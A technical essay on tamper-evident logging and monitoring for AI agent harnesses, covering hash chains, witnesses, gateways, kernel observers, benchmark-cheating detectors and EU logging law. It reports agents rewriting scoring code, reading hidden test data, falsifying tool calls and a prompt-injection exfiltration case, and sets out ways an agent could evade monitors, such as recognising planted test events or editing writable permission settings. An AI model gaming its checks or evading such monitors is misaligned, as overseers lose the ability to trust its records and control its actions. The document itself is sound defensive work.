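An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. For entry 2, the recorder supplies the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The overseer hashes entry 2, combines it with those two hashes in turn and checks that the result matches the root. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

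A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the shorter log that someone saw earlier. Suppose the log grows from four entries to six. The overseer already has the old root, and the recorder supplies a hash covering the two new entries. If the old root and this hash combine to give the new root, the first four entries have not changed.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) uses both proofs in public logs of website certificates, the files that browsers use to confirm a site's identity. Site owners can search these logs for certificates that someone obtained in their name without permission.

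Merkle trees do not stop the log's operator from keeping two versions. A company could give a regulator one log of its agent's work and give its own investigators another, each with valid signatures and proofs. The regulator and the investigators would discover this only if they compared their logs' Merkle roots.

An outside witness can compare the log's roots on behalf of its readers. The witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. If all readers require the witness's signature, the operator cannot maintain two versions of the log without the witness's help. A witness that has signed the root of a log with a million entries would also refuse to sign the root of a version shortened to 900,000. The witness needs only the roots and proofs, so the operator does not have to show it what the agent did.

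*hark*, an early open-source recorder by DevGurav (2026), routes an agent's network traffic through a separate program that enforces the rules and records events. At the end of a run, *hark* can submit a signed root to Sigstore, an existing public log for software signatures. DevGurav argues that an operator's signature can't prove that the operator left the record unaltered, because the operator can rewrite a run and sign the result. If a run has no public entry, the checking tool therefore reports that it has verified "integrity only".

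On a small cloud server, *hark* checked a log of 100,000 events in only 276 milliseconds, and a proof that one event was in the log took only 448 bytes. But a public entry proves only that a log existed by a certain time, so an operator could run the agent three times and publish only the best run. A numbered public entry at the start of every run would make the missing runs visible.

Not every design for agent logs includes a witness yet. In AGTP-LOG, a draft that its author submitted to the IETF in May 2026, the log's operator signs the entries, so an agent without the operator's key cannot forge them. The draft defers the role of witnesses to a later version.

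### The gap before storage

All these methods protect an entry only once the recorder has added it to the secured log. Before then, the record may wait briefly in the computer's memory. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an intruder who gains control of the machine can use this interval to remove evidence of the break-in. Designers of earlier secure logs had assumed that each event was protected as soon as it occurred.

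KennyLoggings, a defence against log tampering, makes the Linux kernel protect each record as the event occurs. An intruder can still delete a record, but overseers can tell that one is missing. The defence slowed programs that generate many records by 8–11%.

HardLog (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) also keeps the records themselves safe by sending them to a separate storage device. Before a rare, security-critical event, the machine waits until the device has stored the log. For more frequent events, it doesn't wait, and the record reaches the device within 15 milliseconds. The average slowdown was 6.3%.

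The same compromise would suit an agent's harness. If a harness uploads its log every 30 seconds and the agent makes a tool call every three seconds, up to ten calls may be unprotected at any moment. The harness could wait for confirmation that the record is stored before letting the agent delete a database or change a permission rule, and upload records of ordinary file reads afterwards.

### Agent Audit Trail

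*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents. Each entry identifies the agent, the session, the type of action and its outcome, and includes a SHA-256 hash of the previous entry. A closing entry contains a hash that summarises the session. Sharif recommends storing this hash in a separate system that only accepts additions, preferably one controlled by someone other than the agent's operator.

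The August 2026 version adds rules about when the recorder must write an entry. If a harness logs a refusal only after the action would have run, the log does not prove that the refusal came in time to stop it. The recorder must therefore log refusals and requests for human approval before that point. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it must also log an action before it runs if the action changes outside data, moves money or delegates work to another agent.

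But the recorder itself labels each entry as written "before" or "after" an action, and the hash chain does not verify the label. In the draft's example, an entry labeled "before" a sanctions check includes the check's duration of 145 milliseconds, which could be known only after the check finished.

Other parts of the draft also give weaker protection than overseers might expect:

- Signatures are optional. An agent with little or no verified identity may write its own log. For other agents, Sharif recommends an independent recorder with its own signing key but does not require one. The instructions for checking a log then tell the reader to use the agent's key, which would make an independent recorder's valid signature look false.
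- Privacy law may require an operator to delete an entry. A "tombstone" then replaces the entry and keeps its old hash, so that the rest of the chain still passes. The draft does not require anyone to sign the deletion, so an intruder with write access could remove an incriminating entry in the same way. Overseers would see that someone had deleted something, but not what it was.
- A session without a closing entry counts as a crash, so a deleted ending could pass for one.
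- To protect privacy, the log contains hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the data. An overseer who has the original command can confirm that it matches, but the log alone does not show which command ran.

Sharif's format is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and not an IETF standard. The IETF's page for the March version lists no group behind it. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

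A broader effort to standardize audit records for agents has also made slow progress. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a meeting to form an IETF working group on the subject. The records would link a user's request to the permissions and actions that followed, even across several companies' systems. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. An individual draft describing a similar design remained on the IETF site and was updated in September.

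### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to connect the log to what the agent had permission to do and what it changed. The system divides the work among separate components:

1. The agent proposes an action under a contract that sets out what it may do and for how long.
2. A gateway allows or refuses the action and signs its decision.
3. An effector carries out allowed actions. No other component has the credentials to make lasting changes.
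4. The recorder signs each event and adds it to a hash chain.
5. A validator checks the complete record, and the system issues a certificate only if the record passes.

The design aims to provide five guarantees:

- **Authorisation:** no action had a lasting or outside effect without valid permission under the contract.
- **Path compliance:** every such action stayed within the limits the gateway had approved.
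- **No effect after refusal:** refused actions left no lasting change.
- **History integrity:** the record is an unaltered account of what happened.
- **Replayability:** repeating the recorded steps with the saved inputs gives the same result and the same changes.

These guarantees depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Secure signatures | Nobody can forge the gateway's or recorder's signature |
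| Secure hashes | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
| Gateway integrity | One gateway makes the official decisions, and its key is safe |
| Recorder integrity | The recorder's key is safe, and it numbers and times entries in order |
| Trace completeness | Every lasting change or outside effect that the system covers enters the record before it takes effect |
| Declared dependencies | Each step lists everything that influenced it |
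| Reliable clock order | The recorder's clock never runs backwards |

The assumptions about signatures and hashes are standard in cryptography, but the other five depend on how people build and run the system. Rhodes and Kang prove an upper limit on the chance that a record passes the validator even though one of the guarantees has failed. This limit is the chance of breaking the cryptography plus the separate chances that the assumptions about trace completeness, declared dependencies and clock order fail. If there is a 1% chance that a change escapes the record, the limit is at least 1%, however strong the cryptography is. The formula has no term for a corrupt recorder or gateway because the proof assumes neither is corrupt.

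The trace is complete if only the effector can make changes and it always waits for the recorder's confirmation before making them. This could work for an agent that acts only through a payment service, but not for a coding agent whose commands can edit files directly under the user's account. The operator would have to route those edits through the effector or accept that the system's guarantees don't cover those files.

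Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one computer. They altered records by replacing, reordering and deleting events, and separately added changes that the gateway had not approved. The validator rejected every altered record in 10,000 trials of each kind and accepted every unmodified one. They say the results confirm that the mechanism works but do not establish its security.

The tests also could not show whether the trace was complete. The validator found the unapproved changes because they were in the record, and it could not have rejected a change that the recorder had missed.

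Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds to each workload, whether it was a single action that normally took 4.1 milliseconds or a batch of 50 parallel actions that took 61.2 milliseconds. A typical eight-event record compressed to 1.1 kilobytes, but the inputs saved for replay could take up 10 to 100 times as much space. The tests did not cover realistic language-model workloads or replay after long storage.

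### An unaltered entry can still be false

A chain can show that an entry has not changed since the recorder wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. Gertler and colleagues noted the same limit for protected storage.

If an altered tool wrapper in the four-entry example had changed "two tests failed" to "all tests passed" before the recorder received the result, the chain values would have been 12, 34, 86 and 23 from the start, and every later check would have passed. New keys, Merkle proofs and witnesses would have protected the false entry from later changes without revealing that it was false. The same would have been true of the falsified tool calls in OpenAI's July evaluations.

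A missing event is hard to detect from the log alone. If the entries are numbered, removing one later leaves a gap, but an event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap. Comparing the log with a second source can reveal the missing event. If a payment provider lists 41 transfers by an agent and the agent's log lists 40, one of the records is wrong.

Chains combined with an outside copy still expose later changes, such as the deletions that many agents in the July evaluations wanted to make. To avoid detection, an agent would have to falsify the record as it was being written, before it knew what investigators would ask. Whether it could do so depends largely on where the recorder runs.

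### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers to build high-risk AI systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor a system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use.

Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, must also log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result.

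The annotated text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. An agent that rewrites its own harness could make such a change, so its log might have to include the edits.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, does not mention tamper evidence, hashes or signatures, so a text file that an administrator could edit might satisfy its wording. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity. It does not mention logs, but a regulator could interpret it as requiring their protection.

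Sharif's draft wrongly attributes to Article 12 a duty to follow recognised standards and a six-month minimum for keeping logs. The six-month minimum comes from Articles 19 and 26.

Technical standards may eventually provide more guidance on protecting logs. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, has a clause on log protection and went out for comment in May. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is to accompany it. Neither was final in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

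The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep certain electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a complete, time-stamped history of changes.

Article 12 covers only high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, while one that repairs a company's website usually would not. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk uses such as hiring, and Sharif still gives that date. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July, postponed it:

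| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

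## Which agent harness designs make tampering visible?

Whether overseers can discover a false entry in a secured log depends on the rest of the harness, including who can change its parts, where the recorder runs, and whether a separate record exists to compare with the log.

The table compares five families of harness design on six questions. The answers describe typical setups, and an operator can set up any of these designs better or worse.

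| Question | Hooks and logs in the agent's own process | Operating-system sandbox with protected settings | Gateway for all tool calls | Kernel or host observer | Isolated virtual machine with outside recorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent write to the component? | Often, because both use the same account | Not to protected files, unless a tool runs outside the sandbox | Not if the gateway runs elsewhere | Only with control of the kernel | Only after escaping from the machine |
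| Does the recorder have higher privilege or its own machine? | No | No, because the harness still writes the log | Often its own machine | Higher privilege | Both |
| Who holds the keys? | The harness, if there are any | Usually there are none | The gateway's operator | The machine's administrator | Someone outside the machine |
| Would anyone notice a missing event? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the service at the other end keeps records | Often, by comparison with the transcript | Yes, if the event crossed the machine's boundary |
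| Who verifies, and when? | The harness, as it runs | The kernel, at each access | The gateway, before each call | A person or program, usually afterwards | An outside verifier, at the start and at intervals |
| What does it cost? | Almost nothing | Little time, but some lost access | Milliseconds per call, and the work of routing every tool | A few per cent of run time | Extra machines and slower updates |

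### Hooks and logs in the agent's own process

Logging inside the harness takes the least work because the owner only has to add code where tool calls already pass. Owners can also monitor Claude Code's settings this way. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits, including new permission rules and hooks, to the running session. According to Anthropic, a hook runs for each change the program detects, so an owner can send a notice of each one to another server.

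That notice is more reliable if the agent cannot edit the hook that sends it. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, an organisation's managed settings take precedence over all others. *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a configuration tool from the security company PromptArmor, includes an option to block hooks defined in user and project settings. But the harness process still runs the hook, and an altered process could skip it.

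Better record-keeping can help even without moving the recorder. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes a read-only layer that turns a coding agent's transcripts into a hash-chained record. The record marks an edit as applied only after the tool reports success, and a task as verified only if a check ran after the last edit. Khan and K S ran a prototype on 45 sessions of one developer's work with GitHub Copilot. Of 3,548 requested edits, 40 had failed or never finished, and a log of requests alone would have shown them as made. They also estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1–35.7%).

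Khan and K S altered one entry in the middle of Soei's 42,398-entry record, and the prototype detected the change. This confirms that the hash chain works, but Soei gets its events from Copilot's own transcripts, so a falsified tool result would enter the record as genuine. The prototype also records only that a check ran, not whether it passed. The researchers have not yet done the evaluation they propose with more developers and other agents.

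Logs inside a process can also be incomplete without any tampering. Atinafu and Cohen logged the files that an agent's training code opened, but warn that their log can miss files opened by other programs the code starts.

### Sandboxes with protected settings

In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel refuses a forbidden write even if someone has altered the harness. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the default setup for its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox typically limits the agent to the current workspace, network access is off, and a separate policy determines when the agent must ask for approval.

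Some folders inside the workspace remain read-only. These include the project's Git folder, according to OpenAI, and Codex's own settings folder, according to a documentation page on Mintlify. Teams can protect more, and an example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the development environment's settings read-only.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write to the working folder and read most of the computer. Anthropic advises restricting file and network access together, because an agent that can edit system files might use them to gain network access. According to the University of Vermont page, the harness itself enforces the rules for file-editing tools, so how well a file is protected can depend on whether the agent uses a shell command or one of those tools.

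One Claude Code mode skips all permission prompts, even for writes to the folders that hold the Git history and Claude Code's settings. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments, and administrators can disable it. OpenAI restricts its own staff in a similar way. *Running Codex safely* shows an administrator's file that allows only modes with the sandbox on.

These protections prevent some changes but reveal few. A refused write usually leaves an error in the transcript, but a write to an unprotected file looks like ordinary work, and the harness still writes the log.

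Atinafu and Cohen measured the effect of protecting one component, the grader. They gave agents based on two small, older models three machine-learning tasks and asked them to improve a score, without telling them to tamper. With each model, the agents changed the scoring code in exactly half of the runs. The test used two agent designs, so one design may account for every attempt. All of the attempts succeeded when the score came from the changed code, and none did when it came from an untouched outside copy.

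The 25–31% increase in run time mentioned earlier came from these runs. When an agent made no edits, locking both the scoring code and the test data added only about 2%. Most of the extra time therefore seems to come from repeated evaluations rather than the lock. The lock protects only the score. A scripted attacker that could no longer change the score still read the hidden test data in every run, until a separate rule blocked it.

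Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, compared six protections on 178 benchmark tasks in which human reviewers had found cheating. They worked out which of the 419 recorded exploits each protection would have made impossible on its own:

| Protection | Share of vulnerable tasks it would have fixed |
|---|---|
| Running the grader in a separate environment | 82–95% for each of four problems: exposed answers, control of trusted files, undeclared inputs to the grader, and scores from an untrusted source |
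| Running the agent under an account with few privileges | About half for exposed answers and control of trusted files |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of what a separate environment achieves for exposed answers |
| Making task files read-only | A third for control of trusted files |
| Restricting what the agent can ask of the kernel | 2% |
| Blocking outgoing network traffic | 2% |

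The researchers did not rerun the agents, which might have found other ways to cheat once a protection blocked the original one. No protection helped when a grader treated a crash as a pass or checked the wrong thing. In one case, a separate grader rebuilt an agent's mathematical proof from scratch and gave it full marks, although the submitted file contained a setting that turned off part of the proof checker.

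### Gateways

A gateway is a program that every tool call must pass through. If only the gateway has the password to a company's database, any use of the database leaves an entry in the gateway's record, even if the agent has altered its own harness. Comparing that record with the transcript reveals calls missing from the transcript. The record does not cover actions that don't go through the gateway, such as a coding agent's direct file edits.

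Gateways add little delay. The prototype from Rhodes and Kang added roughly 2.7 milliseconds to each workload, including 1.1 for the gateway's decision. That total is small compared with a language model's response time, which is often several seconds.

Metere tested a related check by comparing OpenClaw with Enclawed, a hardened version he built. For each action and target, Enclawed compares the number of changes the agent actually made with the number of log entries marked as successful changes. Suppose the log lists three messages to channel A, but the agent sent two to A and one to B. The totals match, but the counts for each channel do not, so the check reports a wrong target. A change with no log entry suggests that an action bypassed the gate, and an entry with no matching change suggests a forged record.

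OpenClaw could not have caught anything, because it has no audit log to compare with other records. Enclawed's perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds, because only one of the test's four categories tested record comparison, using 200 forged entries. The other three tested whether filters recognised suspicious text, such as planted instructions and password-like strings, and Metere generated those messages from the filters' own patterns.

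He also tested Enclawed on messages written by other language models, and it again scored 100%. But the scoring left out messages that neither the filters nor a separate classifier recognised as attacks, so these never counted as misses. When he later added more patterns, Enclawed caught 14.6% more messages containing secrets.

The forged-entry test is still useful because it shows that a simple count can expose a false record when the harness has a trustworthy list of real changes. But Metere assumes that the agent cannot alter the harness process or the stored log. The comparison also doesn't cover what an action returned, so it would miss a test result changed from "fail" to "pass".

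### Observers in the kernel or on the host

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an observer that works with harnesses such as Claude Code without modifying them. The observer uses eBPF to collect the text that the harness exchanges with the model, along with kernel events such as new processes, opened files and network connections. It reads the text at the point where the harness's encryption library handles it unencrypted.

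AgentSight links model responses to system events by tracking every process that descends from the agent, looking for events within 100–500 milliseconds of a response, and matching file names, web addresses and commands that appear in both. Another language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server, disguised as a step in building a program. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model identified an attack. On three ordinary coding jobs, with three runs per job, AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 0.4–4.9% (2.9% on average).

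The researchers reported case studies but no rates of missed attacks or false alarms, and none of the cases involved a tampered harness. The approach should still help with falsified tool calls like those in OpenAI's July evaluations, because it gets the model's request and the command that ran from different sources. An overseer could see that the two differ even if the transcript looked consistent.

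Kernel events would do little to expose a wrapper that changes a test result after the test runs. AgentSight collects model text inside the harness's own process, so that stream is also easier to disrupt than the stream of kernel events.

### Isolated machines with outside recorders

An operator can run the agent in a virtual machine and keep the recorder outside it. Attestation can add evidence that the machine started from approved software, but later checks are still necessary. In the runs where BenchShield's reviewers found cheating, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through, after the agent had done legitimate work.

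BenchShield itself records evidence on the host, outside the agent's workspace, including what the grader received, where the score came from and whether any step failed. It then decides whether a run was clean, was honest but had an opportunity to cheat, or involved cheating. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, it gives no verdict. Zheng, Di and colleagues tested it on 144 runs of known type:

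| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no opportunity to cheat | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with an opportunity to cheat | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield was correct in 96% of the runs where it gave a verdict and in 84% of all runs. It did not classify any cheating run as clean. A language model given the task, the transcript and the result, but no host evidence, was correct only 36% of the time. That comparison probably exaggerates the value of host evidence, because a detector that always output "no cheating" would have been right in 58% of the runs (84 of 144).

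BenchShield's host recorder also has a gap, because it cannot observe the commands that the agent runs inside a container. BenchShield instead relies on the tool calls that the agent's software reports. Harness tampering that falsifies a tool call could therefore make its record of the agent's actions wrong, but not its record of which files reached the grader.

### A combined design for a coding agent

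These designs have different weaknesses, so an operator can use one to compensate for another's. The combined design below is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole.

In one design, a security team approves a read-only image containing the harness, its libraries and its core settings. A verifier outside the machine then uses attestation to confirm that the harness started from that image. The team also lists which parts may change during a session and who may authorise each change.

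Gertler and colleagues propose a portable harness description that would record what the developer released, which parts may change, the settings at the start of a run, every significant change, and the settings at the end. Each change record would include the old and new values, who requested and authorised the change, how long it lasted, and whether anyone reversed it. The proposal is untested, and Claude Code does not yet produce records of individual runs in this form.

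In the **outside recorder** design, the harness runs in one virtual machine and the agent's commands run in another. An observer in the command machine's kernel sends a recorder on separate hardware all process, file and network events, and a hash of each command's output computed before the harness receives that output. The harness sends its transcript to the same recorder.

**Separate keys.** The security team signs approved images, the recorder signs log entries, and an outside witness signs the latest state of the log, each with a different key. None of the keys is on a machine that runs the agent or the harness.

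**Reconciliation.** A program outside both virtual machines compares the transcript with the host record. One tool call can start dozens of processes, so the program first groups related events, much as AgentSight does. A session might then look like this:

| Action | In the transcript | In the host record |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | 14 | 14 |
| Run the tests | 3 | 3 |
| Edit a settings file | 0 | 1 |
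| Download a package | 2 | 1 |

The settings edit needs urgent attention because something changed the file without a matching tool call. The missing download may be harmless if the package was already on the machine. The program also compares output hashes for the three test runs, because the counts would still match if a result had been altered.

**Planted test events.** The comparison is only useful while the instruments work, so overseers regularly run harmless commands that should appear in both records. Suppose the observer loses a fraction *q* of events at random. The chance that at least one of *n* planted events goes missing is

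1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the observer loses 10% of events, overseers who plant 20 test events would detect the loss about 88% of the time. If it loses 1%, they would need to plant about 300 to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

Random loss of events is easier to detect than selective tampering. An altered observer could drop one important event and keep the rest, or an agent could learn to recognise the planted test events and leave them intact. Planted events should therefore resemble ordinary work and occur at unpredictable times.

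Overseers should also plant deliberate mismatches, such as a transcript entry for a command that never ran, to test whether the comparison raises an alarm. They could model these on Metere's forged entries, each of which had a unique label so that the tests would not interfere with one another. In live use, overseers would need the list of labels to avoid mistaking their own tests for attacks, and they would keep it hidden from the agent.

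### A benign update

Suppose the vendor releases a version of the harness that handles long outputs better and shortens them in the transcript. A reviewer on the security team notices that the reconciliation program needs the complete output to compute a matching hash. The team configures the new harness to log a hash of the complete output alongside the shortened text.

The team then builds a new image, runs the planted events on it, and signs a record that links the new image to the previous version. Existing sessions finish on the old image, and new sessions start on the new one. The verifier accepts the new measurements because they match the signed record.

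Without that review, every long output would have caused a mismatch. A team facing thousands of false alarms might have turned off the comparison, which would have removed a safeguard without any tampering by the agent.

### An unauthorised settings change

Suppose that during a task, the agent runs a command that would change a permission rule so that deleting files no longer needs approval. If the rule is part of the read-only image, the write fails and the observer records the attempt. A single failed write, like any refused tool call, is weak evidence of tampering.

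The rule might instead be in a project settings file that the team left writable. The harness reloads the file and applies the new rule immediately. Its settings hook reports the change, and the observer separately records the write and the process that made it. The recorder finds no authorisation for the change, so it pauses the agent and alerts a person. If someone had disabled the hook, the observer's report would still arrive.

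If the agent restored the original rule a minute later, the host record would still contain both edits, but a periodic comparison of the settings could miss them.

Code that altered the permission check in the harness's memory would leave the settings file unchanged. To detect this, the reconciliation program can apply the approved rules to every command in the host record. If it finds a deletion that needed approval but has none on record, the permission check failed, though the cause may still be unknown. This works only if the recorder receives approvals directly from the person who gives them, because an altered harness could forge an approval.

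### Cost, privacy, false alarms and flexibility

The combined design would be expensive to build and maintain, and its total cost can't be worked out from the published overheads of its parts. Operators can limit the running cost by using cheap checks on every session and expensive ones on a few. BenchShield's rule-based verdict needs no language model and takes under two minutes, while its full audit costs $5–10 per run. A team with 200 runs a day would pay $1,000–2,000 a day to audit them all, or $100–200 to audit a random tenth, plus the cost of auditing any others that the cheap checks flagged. A developer on a personal project might reasonably settle for a sandbox and a log on another machine.

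Detailed records also create a privacy risk. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 transcript records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Most were in the agent's own messages and tool calls, so asking developers to type fewer secrets would not solve the problem. An observer like AgentSight would create a second copy of the same material.

Soei removes all message and file contents before storing anything. Its record contained no matches for the same patterns and was a fifth the size of the original transcripts. But investigators cannot recover what a command printed from such a record. One compromise is to keep the reduced record for routine checks and an encrypted full copy for a short period, with a key that investigators can use only after an alert.

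Some monitors also produce too many false alarms. The commercial version of Enclawed includes a monitor for unusual behaviour, which flagged 37,787 of 40,000 harmless messages in one test. The monitor treats 60 messages a minute as suspicious, and the test sent about 250 a second. Metere considers the monitor's response correct because the rate was abnormal, but agents can also work in bursts, so an operator would need to base such limits on real sessions.

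Reconciliation should cause fewer of these alarms because it looks for contradictions rather than unusual activity, but it will still find some harmless contradictions. Atinafu and Cohen did 240 control runs in which the agent changed nothing and the scoring code was unlocked. The reported score differed from the reference score in 11 of them. They labelled these runs inconclusive because they had no other evidence of tampering. Overseers could likewise require a second sign, such as an unexplained write to the harness, before treating a mismatch as tampering.

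Developers may object most to the lost flexibility, because they often add a tool or adjust a rule mid-task and a read-only image would make them wait. The list of changeable parts can reduce this problem by letting them edit project instructions freely and add tools from an approved collection, while the recorder, the grader and the core permission rules stay fixed.

If approval for anything else takes days, some developers will run an unmonitored agent on their own laptops. An operator who wants useful records therefore also has to review changes quickly.
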